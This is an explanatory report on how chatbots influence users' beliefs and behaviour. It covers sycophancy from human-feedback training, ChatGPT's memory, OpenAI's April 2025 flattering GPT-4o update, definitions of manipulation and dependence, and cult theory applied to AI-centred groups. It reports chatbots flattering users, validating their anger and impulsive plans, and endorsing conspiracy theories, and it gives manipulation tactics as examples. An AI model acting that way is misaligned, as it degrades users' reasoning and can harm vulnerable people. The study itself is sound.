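# Persuasive AI and AI-centred groups: evidence of influence on belief and behaviour, and how to measure it

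## How chatbots come to influence the people who use them

A chatbot is a computer program that replies in ordinary language to what a person types or says. The American company OpenAI launched the best-known one, ChatGPT, in November 2022. Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Meta AI work on the same principle. People use chatbots to write, study, program and look things up, and many also talk to them about their private lives. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that between 2% and 24% of use is for companionship, emotional support or personal advice. The estimates vary this much mostly because researchers count such use differently.

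Conversations with chatbots can change what people believe and do. A chatbot can persuade someone to adopt or abandon an opinion. Some users have come to depend on a chatbot, developed delusions while talking to it, or joined groups whose beliefs centre on it. Others report that it made them happier or less suicidal. It is hard to tell how much of this the chatbot causes, and it helps to know first how developers make these systems.

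### Training, and why it produces flattery

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network that uses a very large set of adjustable numbers to turn input text into output text. Developers train it in two phases. In pre-training, the network repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word in enormous amounts of text. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the numbers to make the correct continuation more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly. In post-training, developers teach it to answer questions politely and refuse some requests.

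OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company post-trains its models. Staff first train the model on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's written rules, and whether users like it. The weight the company gives each signal shapes the model's final behaviour.

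When the scores come from people, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People like to hear that they are right, and Dohnány and colleagues point to confirmation bias (a preference for information that fits what one already believes), motivated reasoning (thinking one's way to a comforting conclusion) and a liking for people similar to oneself. A rater with these habits scores an agreeable answer a little higher than it deserves, and training on many such ratings can turn that slight preference into a regular tendency of the model. This tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it more bluntly as answers that exploit quirks in the people who rate them, so that they look better without being better.

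This can happen without developers intending it. They train chatbots on user approval as a proxy for long-term benefit to the user, because approval is easier to measure, but the two diverge. Dohnány and colleagues compare this to universities that count citations when they want to reward good research. Developers also can't simply inspect the network to see what it has learned. In one study that Dohnány and colleagues cite, training models to sound more empathetic also made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories and endorse users' mistakes. Users have trouble correcting for these problems because they tend to underestimate how sycophantic a chatbot is, and because its prose is just as fluent and confident when the content is wrong.

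### Long conversations, personas and memory

A model's weights, the numbers set during training, don't change while someone talks to it. Each time the user sends a message, the software gives the model the conversation so far to continue, so everything the user has written helps shape the next answer. This hardly matters in a short exchange about a recipe, but over hundreds of messages the user's own beliefs, tone and favourite words become a large part of the model's input.

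Dohnány and colleagues, several of whom are psychiatrists, think that this can set up a loop. A user voices a suspicion, such as that colleagues are plotting, and the chatbot agrees in the tone of a knowledgeable outsider. The user becomes more certain and says so, and the chatbot's next answer is then based partly on that more confident statement. The paper's title refers to *folie à deux*, a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. Two of the psychiatrists have seen similar dynamics among their own patients in British clinics, but the paper's test of the loop used simulated users, so the loop remains a hypothesis about real ones. Dohnány and colleagues also note that developers' safety tests often consist of short, scripted conversations, while real conversations can run for days.

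The same adaptation produces personas. A persona is a stable character, with a name and manner, that a chatbot takes on in conversation. A user can ask for one, or one can form gradually as the model adjusts its style to what the user has revealed. Dohnány and colleagues found little direct evidence that this humanlike character is what makes people believe the chatbot. In one study of general-knowledge questions, the intelligence people attributed to the chatbot predicted changes in their beliefs better than the consciousness they attributed to it.

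For about the first year after ChatGPT's release, a new chat carried over little from earlier ones. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) records how this changed. In February 2024 the company began testing "saved memories", short notes that carry over from one chat to the next, and by September 2024 both free and paying users had them. On 10 April 2025 it extended memory to all of a user's past conversations for Plus and Pro subscribers. Free users got a lighter version that covers recent conversations from 3 June 2025. Users can switch memory off, but deleting a chat does not delete what ChatGPT has saved from it.

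The programmer Willison (2025) observed that ChatGPT could now behave as if it recalled earlier conversations, which made "a huge difference" to how it worked. This is mostly a convenience, as in OpenAI's example of a birthday card for a toddler who loves jellyfish. But for someone who has spent weeks developing a grand theory or a romance with a persona, a new chat may no longer be a fresh start. OpenAI has seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but says it has no evidence that memory does so broadly.

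### Spring 2025 and the end of GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, two weeks after expanding ChatGPT's memory, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that had run in ChatGPT since May 2024. The rollout finished the next day. The updated model was much more flattering and, by OpenAI's account, also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. On the night of 27 April, staff changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's messages, to limit the damage. On 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

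OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it wrote that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

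OpenAI's testing also failed to catch the problem. The new model did well on the company's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the model because of the users' reaction. User approval had thus helped to skew the model in training and then helped to get it released. OpenAI has since said that the decision was wrong and promised to test for sycophancy before launches.

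*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that a support group had collected from people who believed a chatbot had harmed them or someone close to them. Of these, 86 gave a date for when the harm began, and the dates cluster between April and September 2025. The paper notes that this coincides with both the update and the wider memory, but states that it cannot infer a cause. Caution is justified because the number of users was rising fast, and because the group gathered its reports between August 2025 and February 2026, when harms from the spring and summer would have been fresh in people's minds. The withdrawn update was also live for only about five days, too short to explain a six-month cluster by itself. However, the wider memory stayed in place, and so did GPT-4o, which had a reputation for pleasing people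 even after the update was withdrawn.

That reputation made GPT-4o hard to retire. OpenAI withdrew it in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, then brought it back for paying subscribers after they protested. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some had become attached to it. When OpenAI (2026) announced the final withdrawal, it acknowledged that these users preferred the model's warmth and said that 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. On a service of ChatGPT's size, that could mean hundreds of thousands of people.

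OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep using it in custom versions of the chatbot until 3 April. For outside developers, who use a separate programming interface, OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduled the version labelled "chatgpt-4o-latest" for removal on 17 February 2026, but OpenAI's current schedule keeps two older versions available until 14 January 2027.

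### How many people use chatbots

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the April 2025 update. In early December 2026 it had about 1.2 billion, more than 100 million of them paying, according to company figures (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). More than half of its active users write mainly in a language other than English.

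People also use ChatGPT more over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that, in a sample of accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026, people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in early 2026, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2%, according to estimates from the data firm Apptopia published in Fortune (2026). Many people come across a chatbot without seeking one out. Epoch AI, a research group, attributes Meta AI's claimed billion monthly users to its placement inside WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram.

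ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, so if it seriously harmed one in ten thousand of them, it would harm 120,000 people. But in any given month many of those users will fall ill, leave a partner or take up a strange belief, and most of them will have used a chatbot recently whether or not it played any part. Many alarming stories could therefore accumulate whether chatbots have a large effect or none.

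### Three routes of influence

Sometimes a person or organisation deliberately uses a chatbot to persuade. A campaign can instruct one to argue for its candidate, a shop can have one push the more expensive product, and a fraudster can use one to hold hundreds of friendly conversations at once. In these cases, much depends on how well the model argues and whether its methods are fair.

A chatbot's habits can also influence a user without anyone intending it. The clearest case is OpenAI's April 2025 update, in which the model endorsed doubts and anger that users themselves had expressed. No one at OpenAI set out to encourage rash decisions, but the company's choices contributed to the outcome. It chose the reward signals and released the model despite the misgivings of some of its own testers.

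People also form groups around an AI system or beliefs about AI. One example is Spiralism, the writer Adele Lopez's name for a loose online belief system from 2025 built around chatbot personas that talk about spirals, recursion and awakening. Members of these groups also persuade one another by offering approval, a shared vocabulary and a reason to stay, as members of any movement do.

One person can experience all of these kinds of influence. Someone might arrive at a persona alone, after months of talking to a chatbot that flatters them and remembers what they said, then post about it, find others with similar personas, and end up using a chatbot to write material that recruits new members. But evidence about one kind of influence doesn't easily carry over to another. An experiment in which a model argues about tax policy for ten minutes is weak evidence of how a persona affects someone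 who has confided in it for a year.

### The statistical terms

An imaginary experiment illustrates a few terms that recur in research on influence. Suppose that 1,000 people rate their support for a new tax on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly picks a topic for each person to discuss with a chatbot, with a 50% chance of either the tax, which the chatbot argues for, or gardening. Afterwards, everyone rates the tax again.

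The coin toss is random assignment. Because chance alone decides who gets which conversation, the two groups start out alike on average in age, politics, loneliness and every other trait, including those nobody measured. The gardeners are the control group, and they show what would have happened without the argument. If the other group ends up more favourable than the gardeners by more than chance would explain, the argument caused the difference. Without random assignment, the difference could have another cause. For example, heavy users of chatbots may be lonelier than light users because chatbots make people lonely, or because lonely people talk to chatbots more.

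Even a perfectly randomised experiment shows effects only on the outcomes someone chose to measure. Companies constantly run such experiments, called "A/B tests". OpenAI's test of the flattering version of GPT-4o showed that people liked the model, but it was not set up to detect sycophancy.

Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages. ChatGPT's share of the app market fell from 69.1% to 45.3%, a drop of 23.8 percentage points, or about 34% of its starting share. The choice between percentage points and relative change matters most for rare events, where a rise from 1% to 2% is one percentage point but also a doubling.

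The standard deviation is roughly people's typical distance from the average. If average support for the tax is 50, the standard deviation is 20, and the ratings follow the usual bell shape, about two thirds of people fall between 30 and 70. Researchers often divide an effect by the standard deviation to compare studies that used different scales. If the chatbot raises support by 4 points, the effect is 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to being more supportive than about 58% of it.

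A different 1,000 people would have given a slightly different result, and a confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. With 500 people in each group, the 95% interval around the 4-point effect runs from about 1.5 to 6.5. If researchers repeated the study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. With only 50 people in each group, the interval would run from about −4 to 12. That range includes zero, so the smaller study could not rule out that the chatbot had no effect, or even a slight effect in the opposite direction. The interval accounts only for chance variation. If only people with a grievance answer a survey, collecting more answers will narrow the interval but leave the result just as biased.

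## Definitions of persuasion, manipulation and dependence

Suppose the chatbot in the imaginary tax experiment raises support by 4 points. It may have explained what the tax would pay for, invented a study, or made people feel selfish for opposing it. Any of these could produce the same increase, so we can't tell from its size alone whether the influence was fair. Judging fairness requires definitions, which philosophers have disputed for decades.

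### Forms of influence

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) uses "persuasion" for any influence on beliefs or actions that a person could, at least in theory, resist. This includes both rational persuasion and manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), by an overlapping team at Google DeepMind, bases its experiments on the same scheme. The table gives the main terms, using the made-up example of a gym chatbot designed to get a member to renew.

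| Form of influence | How it works | What the gym's chatbot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence | Shows her that membership costs her less per visit than day tickets |
| Manipulation | Exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage her decision-making | Tells her that leaving would prove she never finishes anything |
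| Deception | A kind of manipulation that plants false beliefs | Invents a price rise for anyone who rejoins later |
| Coercion | Uses threats or force to restrict her options | Threatens to publish her private messages unless she renews |
| Nudging | Changes how the options appear but leaves them all open | Lists renewal first, with the box already ticked |

Real conversations can mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites scientifically proven health benefits but also shames the client about their body. The boundaries between categories are also unclear. They classify a chatbot's threat to end the conversation as a manipulative strategy, though it resembles mild coercion.

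Nudging causes the most disagreement. Akbulut and colleagues treat it as distinct from manipulation, but Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, think that some nudges are manipulative, depending on whether they are hidden and whether they exploit a weakness or correct one. By these criteria, a nutrition label is not manipulative, but placing salad at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is, since it influences diners without their noticing.

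### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Rational persuasion and manipulation can both cause what El-Sayed and colleagues call outcome harm. In their example, good arguments persuade someone to give a child a nutritious meal, but the person has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to reason and decide for themselves, and in this scheme only manipulation causes it.

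El-Sayed and colleagues focus on process harm partly because outcomes vary from person to person. A chatbot that persuades people to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. Developers can't foresee every such case, but they can check whether a model invents statistics or plays on guilt.

Susser and colleagues accept that if the process of manipulation itself does harm, then manipulation harms even the people it benefits. They imagine someone who suddenly loses a lifelong bad habit and is glad, but is also confused and suspicious about the cause. They allow that a large enough benefit, such as saving a life, could justify the harm.

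Others doubt that manipulation always harms a person's autonomy. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, Klenk and Hancock argue that a victim of manipulation can still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims a loss of autonomy has to show it by experiment. Sarah Buss, as summarised in Robert Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), points out that manipulation usually leaves the choice with its target, that people often find it benign, and that courtship may even require it.

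This dispute affects measurement. Akbulut and colleagues use the frequency of manipulative cues in a model's answers as a stand-in for process harm. This measures what the model did, but not whether anyone reasoned worse because of it. They separately measured how much people changed, which the frequency of cues did not consistently predict.

### Three test cases

A chatbot that talks someone out of a conspiracy theory using only true facts is using rational persuasion, provided the facts are relevant and the person can understand them. This is still the case if the chatbot chooses its arguments to suit the person, since El-Sayed and colleagues see little process harm in personalisation as such. The person may also take much of what the chatbot says on trust. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, notes that people often accept testimony without conscious deliberation,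 and that this hardly makes testimony manipulative.

But true facts can mislead. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, gives the example of a news channel that reports one real crime after another by members of one group to suggest that the group is unusually criminal. Tarsney therefore proposes a test that doesn't depend on whether each statement is true. A chatbot's statement is deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse if they had all the relevant information and enough time to think. It is manipulative if it leads them away from the choices they would endorse under the same conditions.

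Researchers could approximate this test by giving the former conspiracy theorist the best material from all sides and a week to read it, then asking whether they stand by their change of mind. Agreeing on what information is relevant would be hard, especially with someone who believes that official sources lie.

Now suppose that the chatbot succeeds by using false claims, such as an invented confession by the theory's founder. The outcome may be good, because the person has given up a false belief. The process is still manipulative by El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, because the chatbot misrepresented information. Tarsney also rejects deception for people's own good, such as hiding evidence of a vaccine's side effects so that people rightly believe vaccines are generally safe. In practice, developers or regulators would have to decide which beliefs deserve such help.

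The chatbot's confession may also have been an accidental falsehood, which language models often produce. Akbulut and colleagues define deception as deliberately causing false beliefs, so such a falsehood would not count, although it would mislead the user just as much.

A chatbot that flatters without any aim is harder to classify. OpenAI's April 2025 update, which was unintentionally flattering, is close to such a case. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition doesn't mention aims. It covers output that is likely to shape, reinforce or change what people believe, want or do, that exploits biases or misrepresents information, and that is likely to degrade their decision-making. Overpraising a birthday poem probably doesn't meet these conditions, but telling someone that their plan to stop taking their medication is brave probably does, because it exploits their wish to be right and discourages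 second thoughts.

Akbulut and colleagues (2026) define manipulation more narrowly, as "deliberately" circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason. Read strictly, "deliberately" excludes flattery with no aim, however harmful.

### Whether manipulation needs an intention

Many philosophers would keep the word "deliberately" in the definition of manipulation. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting their weaknesses. Noggle's 1996 account describes it as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them, as Iago does when he fills Othello with unwarranted suspicion. If manipulation requires intention and chatbots have none, people can use a chatbot to manipulate others, but the chatbot itself can't manipulate anyone. Whether language models have intentions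 is disputed. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts Montemayor, who denies that they have communicative intentions, with Attah, who thinks they may have them in a weak sense.

Requiring intent causes problems even when the manipulator is human. In the philosopher Kate Manne's example, a woman called Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents seem to be a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, yet Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Small children also seem to manipulate their parents before they can form complicated plans. Marcia Baron concludes that it is enough for a manipulator to want someone to do something and to be reckless about how to get them to do it.

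Noggle's encyclopedia entry applies the problem to software. Suppose an algorithm tests many versions of an app's screens and keeps the one that produces the most sales. It may end up with tricks that people would call manipulation if a designer had chosen them. Noggle lists several possible responses without endorsing one. Philosophers could drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, deny that the software manipulates, or say that it does so only in a looser sense. They could also blame designers who took too little care to prevent such tricks.

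Klenk responds by defining manipulation in terms of indifference. On this view, influence is manipulative if it aims to be effective and a wish to show people good reasons doesn't explain the method. A fraudster who pretends to be someone's child in distress cares whether the message works, not whether it gives the parent a good reason to pay. Klenk allows the aim to be a function, so influence can be manipulative without anyone intending to trick people. For example, the function of a video site's "watch next" button may be to keep people watching.

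This fits flattery well. The flattering chatbot may have no aim of its own, but training on user approval gave its flattery the function of pleasing users, whether or not it shows them good reasons. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) similarly treats a model as having an incentive for any behaviour that increases its reward in training.

However, Klenk recognises that the definition may be too broad. A language model fundamentally predicts text, which isn't the same as showing people reasons, so every answer could count as manipulative, including a correct explanation of photosynthesis. Klenk's possible remedy is to compare the model's answer with the one it would have given if it had aimed to reveal reasons. A large difference would indicate manipulation, but someone would first have to work out what that other answer would have been.

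Klenk also disagrees with Susser and colleagues about whether manipulation must be hidden. Klenk thinks an estate agent who fills a kitchen with the smell of fresh cookies manipulates house buyers even if they know why the agent did it. Susser and colleagues reply that open temptation is usually a failed attempt at hidden temptation, and that people who recognise an influence can take it into account. If they are right, warning users that a chatbot tends to flatter them would do much to solve the problem. If Klenk is right, the flattery would remain manipulative, and relying on warnings would shift the burden of dealing with it from companies to users.

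Tarsney leaves out mental states because a system that can persuade voters to support an authoritarian politician is dangerous whatever happens inside it. But Tarsney concedes that intentions could help predict behaviour, since a system that intends to deceive may do so in more situations than one that merely makes mistakes.

People disagree partly because they use "manipulation" both to blame someone and to describe what happened to the victim. Blame depends on intention or carelessness, and with a chatbot the careless party is usually a company. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests inferring a system's intention from what its designer or user wants, what the product is for, or what effects were foreseeable. But researchers who want to know whether a chatbot weakens its users' reasoning don't have to settle questions of intention or blame. For their purposes, manipulation is persuasion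 that works by bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason, including flattery that does this.

### Situational disempowerment

Another approach is to look at how the conversation leaves the user rather than at the chatbot's methods. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They consider a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. They define values as lasting principles that guide someone across many situations, not passing preferences.

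Their example is a person deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might distort the person's beliefs by convincing them that the site is degraded scrubland when it is a forest with endangered species. Or the person might know the facts and care about the forest, but be subtly pressured to accept that economic needs should override environmental protection. Pressure in either direction would distort their value judgement. Finally, the person might understand the forest's importance and want to protect it, but be too busy to write to the authorities and have the chatbot draft a public comment. If the comment misstates their position, their action no longer fits their values.

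None of this requires manipulation, since the comment might misstate the person's view by mistake. Manipulation can also occur without lasting disempowerment. Noggle describes a man who manipulates a friend into keeping her own resolution to leave an abusive partner. Her action fits her values, even though his method was unfair.

Sharma and colleagues deliberately exclude several things that people often worry about:

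- **Behaviour change.** Most technology changes what people do, and designers usually intend it to. The change disempowers people only if it makes their beliefs less accurate or their actions less faithful to their values.
- **Loss of skill.** Someone who uses GPS may lose the ability to navigate by the stars but can still see the world accurately and act on their values. Losing a skill disempowers people only when they need it for one of those things.
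- **Deference.** Children rightly defer to their parents, and some adults choose relationships in which another person has authority. Deference can create a risk, especially without informed consent, but it isn't itself the harm.

These exclusions keep the concept from covering nearly all use of technology. They also mean that two people who follow a chatbot's advice equally closely can be classified differently, because one would endorse the results and the other wouldn't.

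A transcript rarely shows what someone's authentic values are, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measure disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation will distort beliefs, judgements or actions. They compare it to a doctor's power over a patient, which creates a risk whether or not the doctor abuses it. They count disempowerment as having occurred when there are signs of it, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting sending a message the chatbot wrote.

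Regret is a useful but incomplete sign, as they acknowledge, because a user may never return to express it. A harder case is someone whose values a chatbot has changed so thoroughly that they regret nothing. Their judgements and actions fit their new values, so an observer would need to know how they came to hold those values before calling them inauthentic. Religious conversion and membership of a close-knit group raise the same difficulty.

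### Reliance, attachment, dependence and addiction

A person relies on a chatbot if they regularly count on it to do something, and this can be entirely sensible. A programmer who uses one every day relies on it, but may still be able to work without it, though more slowly.

Emotional attachment is a bond with the chatbot or its persona. The person enjoys its company, would miss it, and may think of it as a friend or partner. Someone can be attached to a persona they talk to once a week, and a programmer may feel nothing for a tool they use eight hours a day. Sharma and colleagues rate attachment separately from reliance, on a scale that runs from pleasant routines, through feeling that the chatbot "understand[s] me better than anyone", to losing one's sense of self without it.

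Dependence is reliance that a person finds hard to reduce and that displaces their own judgement, relationships or duties. A blind person who uses a chatbot to read their letters might struggle without it, but they aren't dependent in this sense, because the chatbot gives them more control over their affairs and displaces none of these things. Someone who can't decide what to say to their sister without asking a chatbot, and who has stopped talking to friends about such things, is dependent.

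Sharma and colleagues use a somewhat different scale for "reliance and dependency", based mainly on how well the person functions without the chatbot. At the moderate level, the person has difficulty functioning without it and is distressed when it is unavailable. At the severe level, the person can't get through the day without it. The researchers treat both reliance and attachment as factors that may make disempowerment more likely, not as disempowerment itself.

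Addiction is a stronger claim than dependence. The World Health Organization's definition of gaming disorder can serve as a model. It requires that a person has lost control over the activity, gives it growing priority over the rest of life, and continues despite harm. The pattern must also seriously impair their life, normally for at least a year. By that standard, a chatbot user might qualify if they repeatedly tried and failed to stop, and kept going for a year or more while losing a job or a marriage over it. Feeling miserable when the service goes down would not be enough on its own.

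Researchers can't tell these conditions apart just by counting the hours a person spends with a chatbot. They also need to know what happens when the person tries to cut down and what the chatbot has replaced, so some use questionnaires.

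## Definitions of a cult and how they fit AI-centred groups

People can depend on a chatbot without belonging to a group. Calling them cult members adds the claim that someone or something controls how they live and think. Since the 1950s, psychiatrists, sociologists and former cult members have argued about how to define this kind of control. They developed their definitions by studying prisons, communes and churches, all of which were run by humans.

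### Lifton's criteria and Hassan's checklist

In 1954 and 1955 the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed people in Hong Kong who had been through "thought reform", a Chinese Communist programme that made people confess to past evil and then re-educated them. Journalists called it brainwashing, but Lifton rejected the popular picture of brainwashing as an irresistible, magical technique. In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, Lifton (1961) used the experiences of forty people, Chinese and Western, to derive eight criteria for judging any environment.

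| Criterion | What Lifton means by it |
|---|---|
| Milieu control | Those in charge control what people see, hear, read and say, and as far as possible what they tell themselves |
| Mystical manipulation | Leaders provoke behaviour and feelings that seem spontaneous, in the name of a higher purpose |
| Demand for purity | The doctrine divides the world into absolute good and evil, and people feel guilt and shame because nobody can be pure enough |
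| Cult of confession | People must confess repeatedly, even to things they did not do, because the group claims to own their minds |
| Sacred science | Nobody may question the doctrine, which supposedly has both moral authority and scientific precision |
| Loading the language | Short, final-sounding phrases cut off thought, as "bourgeois mentality" did for any wish to express oneself |
| Doctrine over person | People reinterpret their own memories and feelings until they fit the doctrine |
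| Dispensing of existence | The group decides who has a right to exist, and conversion seems the only way to earn it |

Lifton warned that quick comparisons can mislead, because no environment is completely "totalist" (his word for one that makes all-or-nothing claims on people) and many moderate environments show some of the signs. He also thought an extreme environment could enrich someone's life if they had the chance to leave and the inner capacity to use the experience.

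In a 1989 preface, Lifton defined cults as groups with patterns of thought reform, manipulation from above that exploits ordinary members, and a charismatic leader who increasingly becomes the object of worship. By then, people trying to get recruits out of such groups were using his chapter on the eight criteria of thought reform. Cult leaders were also studying it, ostensibly to avoid the patterns it describes.

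Steven Hassan, an American counsellor and former member of the Unification Church, turned ideas like these into a checklist. The BITE model, named for behaviour, information, thought and emotional control, has 50 numbered items in the version published in *BITE Model of Authoritarian Control* (Hassan, 2023). Half of the items concern behaviour, ranging from regulating diet to torture and murder. A group doesn't have to meet them all. In *The BITE Model*, Hassan looks for a few major behaviours under each heading and asks whether their overall effect promotes dependency and obedience to a leader or cause.

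Many of the items are concrete enough for an investigator to check, such as whether a group discourages contact with former members. But the list gives no weights or clear threshold. It also includes praying, meditating and singing as possible ways of stopping thought, and a convent would match many of its items. The four headings may not measure different things either, since Psychiatric Times' *Putting the New Framework into Practice* (2022) reports that they reduce statistically to nearly one factor.

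### Charismatic authority

The idea of a charismatic leader comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (Weber, 1922) distinguishes three reasons why people accept authority as legitimate. They may obey a judge because the law gives judges their power, or a chief because custom gives chiefs theirs. They obey a charismatic leader because they believe the leader personally has supernatural or at least exceptional powers.

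Charisma in Weber's sense depends on how followers regard the leader, whether or not the leader deserves it. Weber deliberately treated prophets, war heroes and possible swindlers alike, so calling a leader charismatic in this sense implies nothing about harm. Followers feel a duty to recognise the leader's mission. They also expect proof, originally miracles, and a leader who goes too long without benefiting them will probably lose their obedience.

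Weber also separated authority from other kinds of influence. Under authority, people follow a command because it is a command, whatever they think of its content. Someone who gets their way through sexual attractiveness or skill in discussion does not have authority on that basis alone.

### The brainwashing dispute

In the 1970s many parents in Britain and America feared that the Unification Church, founded by the Korean Sun Myung Moon, had brainwashed their adult children. Some paid tens of thousands of pounds or dollars to "deprogrammers", who kidnapped members and locked them up until they gave up their beliefs. The members might have needed rescuing if brainwashing was real, but otherwise the deprogrammers were simply committing crimes against people who had changed their religion.

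Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, investigated how people came to join the Church. Barker (2011) recounts in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* that a member invited her to study it, but that agreeing terms, which included independent funding and a complete British membership list, took about two years. She lived in its centres for days or weeks at a time and interviewed randomly chosen members, usually for eight hours or more. She also followed more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979.

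About 90% of the people at the workshops did not join, and most of those who did left voluntarily within two years. According to The Spectator's 1984 review of her book on the study, 10% of attendees joined for more than a week, and 4% of all attendees were full-time members two years later.

An American study found much the same. Galanter's *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980) followed people through a 21-day sequence of Unification Church workshops. 71% left after the first two days, and 9% eventually joined. Those who joined had weaker personal ties outside the Church than those who dropped out late, although the two groups held similar beliefs and felt equally close to the Church. The study had only 104 participants, so this comparison includes only about nine joiners. Still, it suggests that weak outside ties may matter as much as belief in whether someone joins.

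Barker concluded that the Church's techniques were neither irresistible nor irreversible, and her figures support this. She also found that people overestimated the Church's size. Many believed it had tens or even hundreds of thousands of members in Britain, when it had fewer than 150. Students in British Columbia told her there were hundreds of members there, but she found four. Members who hand out leaflets on busy streets, or post constantly online, can make a small movement look large.

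Another critic, Richardson, argues in *A critique of brainwashing claims* that even the early research behind the theory, Lifton's and Edgar Schein's studies of captives, found that the techniques generally achieved only outward compliance. In the American Psychological Association's *Memorandum* (1987), one of its boards rejected a report on deceptive persuasion for lacking scientific rigour. One outside reviewer wrote that the term "brainwashing" explains nothing, and the other wrote that the field had no good, hard data. However, the board said it did not have enough information to take a position, so the memorandum does not rule out that cults manipulate people.

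Many scholars avoid the word "cult". Thomas and Graham-Hyde (2024) write in *The C Word* that several academic fields have shown the term to be unfit for purpose at best and destructive at worst. Inform, a charity that Barker founded to provide information on minority religions, explains in *When is a Group a Cult?* that the label often reveals more about the speaker's attitude than about the group. Inform prefers to describe what a movement believes and does.

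Academics usually use "new religious movement" instead of "cult", but the term does not fit every group it is applied to. The Hare Krishna movement traces its origins to a monk born in 1486, and the Brahma Kumaris see themselves as a spiritual or educational movement rather than a religion. The term fits AI-centred groups only loosely because, although they are new, some of their members would say that they are doing research, not practising a religion.

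According to Psychiatric Times' *Clinical Update Cults*, many mental health professionals are comfortable with the word "cult", perhaps because they are more likely to see people who were harmed. Clinicians meet few contented members, and visiting sociologists can study only groups that let them in, so both have skewed samples. Defenders of the brainwashing theory reply that it never required a technique that works on everyone, and they consider turning 4% of workshop visitors into full-time members a remarkable success.

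Another reply is that brainwashing is mainly a way to keep members, so it doesn't matter that most visitors don't join. In *Exit Cost Analysis* (1998), the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki treats it as one of several things that can make a religious community hard to leave. Janja Lalich, who studied the Heaven's Gate group that died by mass suicide in 1997, has a similar view. In *Using the Bounded Choice Model as an Analytical Tool* (2004), she describes how a charismatic leader, a transcendent belief system, and systems of control and influence can interact to form a "self-sealing system". Members still make choices, but only within bounds that the system sets. Critics object that nobody has shown that totalist groups lose members more slowly than other new religions, and most of Barker's joiners did leave.

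The two sides of the brainwashing debate are partly answering different questions. *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing* (2020) finds that sociologists have been unclear about whether brainwashing is a psychological condition or a social programme. Barker's figures are strong evidence against a programme that reliably produces the condition, but much weaker evidence about what a group does to the few who stay. To establish that, an investigator would have to look at the group's rules and what happens to people who break them.

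### Whether a chatbot can be the leader

In *The Guru in Your Pocket*, the religion scholar Morgan Shipley (2026) argues that people can have something like a charismatic relationship with AI, even though it has no creed, congregation or membership. A chatbot answers almost instantly, adapts to the user's circumstances, remembers earlier requests and can tell someone what their suffering means. Over time, the user may come to see it as a uniquely perceptive guide. Unlike a human guru, whose followers recognise the guru's authority together, a chatbot can win recognition "one person at a time". One of Shipley's examples is GitaGPT, which uses avatars of the Hindu god Krishna to give personal guidance based on the Bhagavad Gita.

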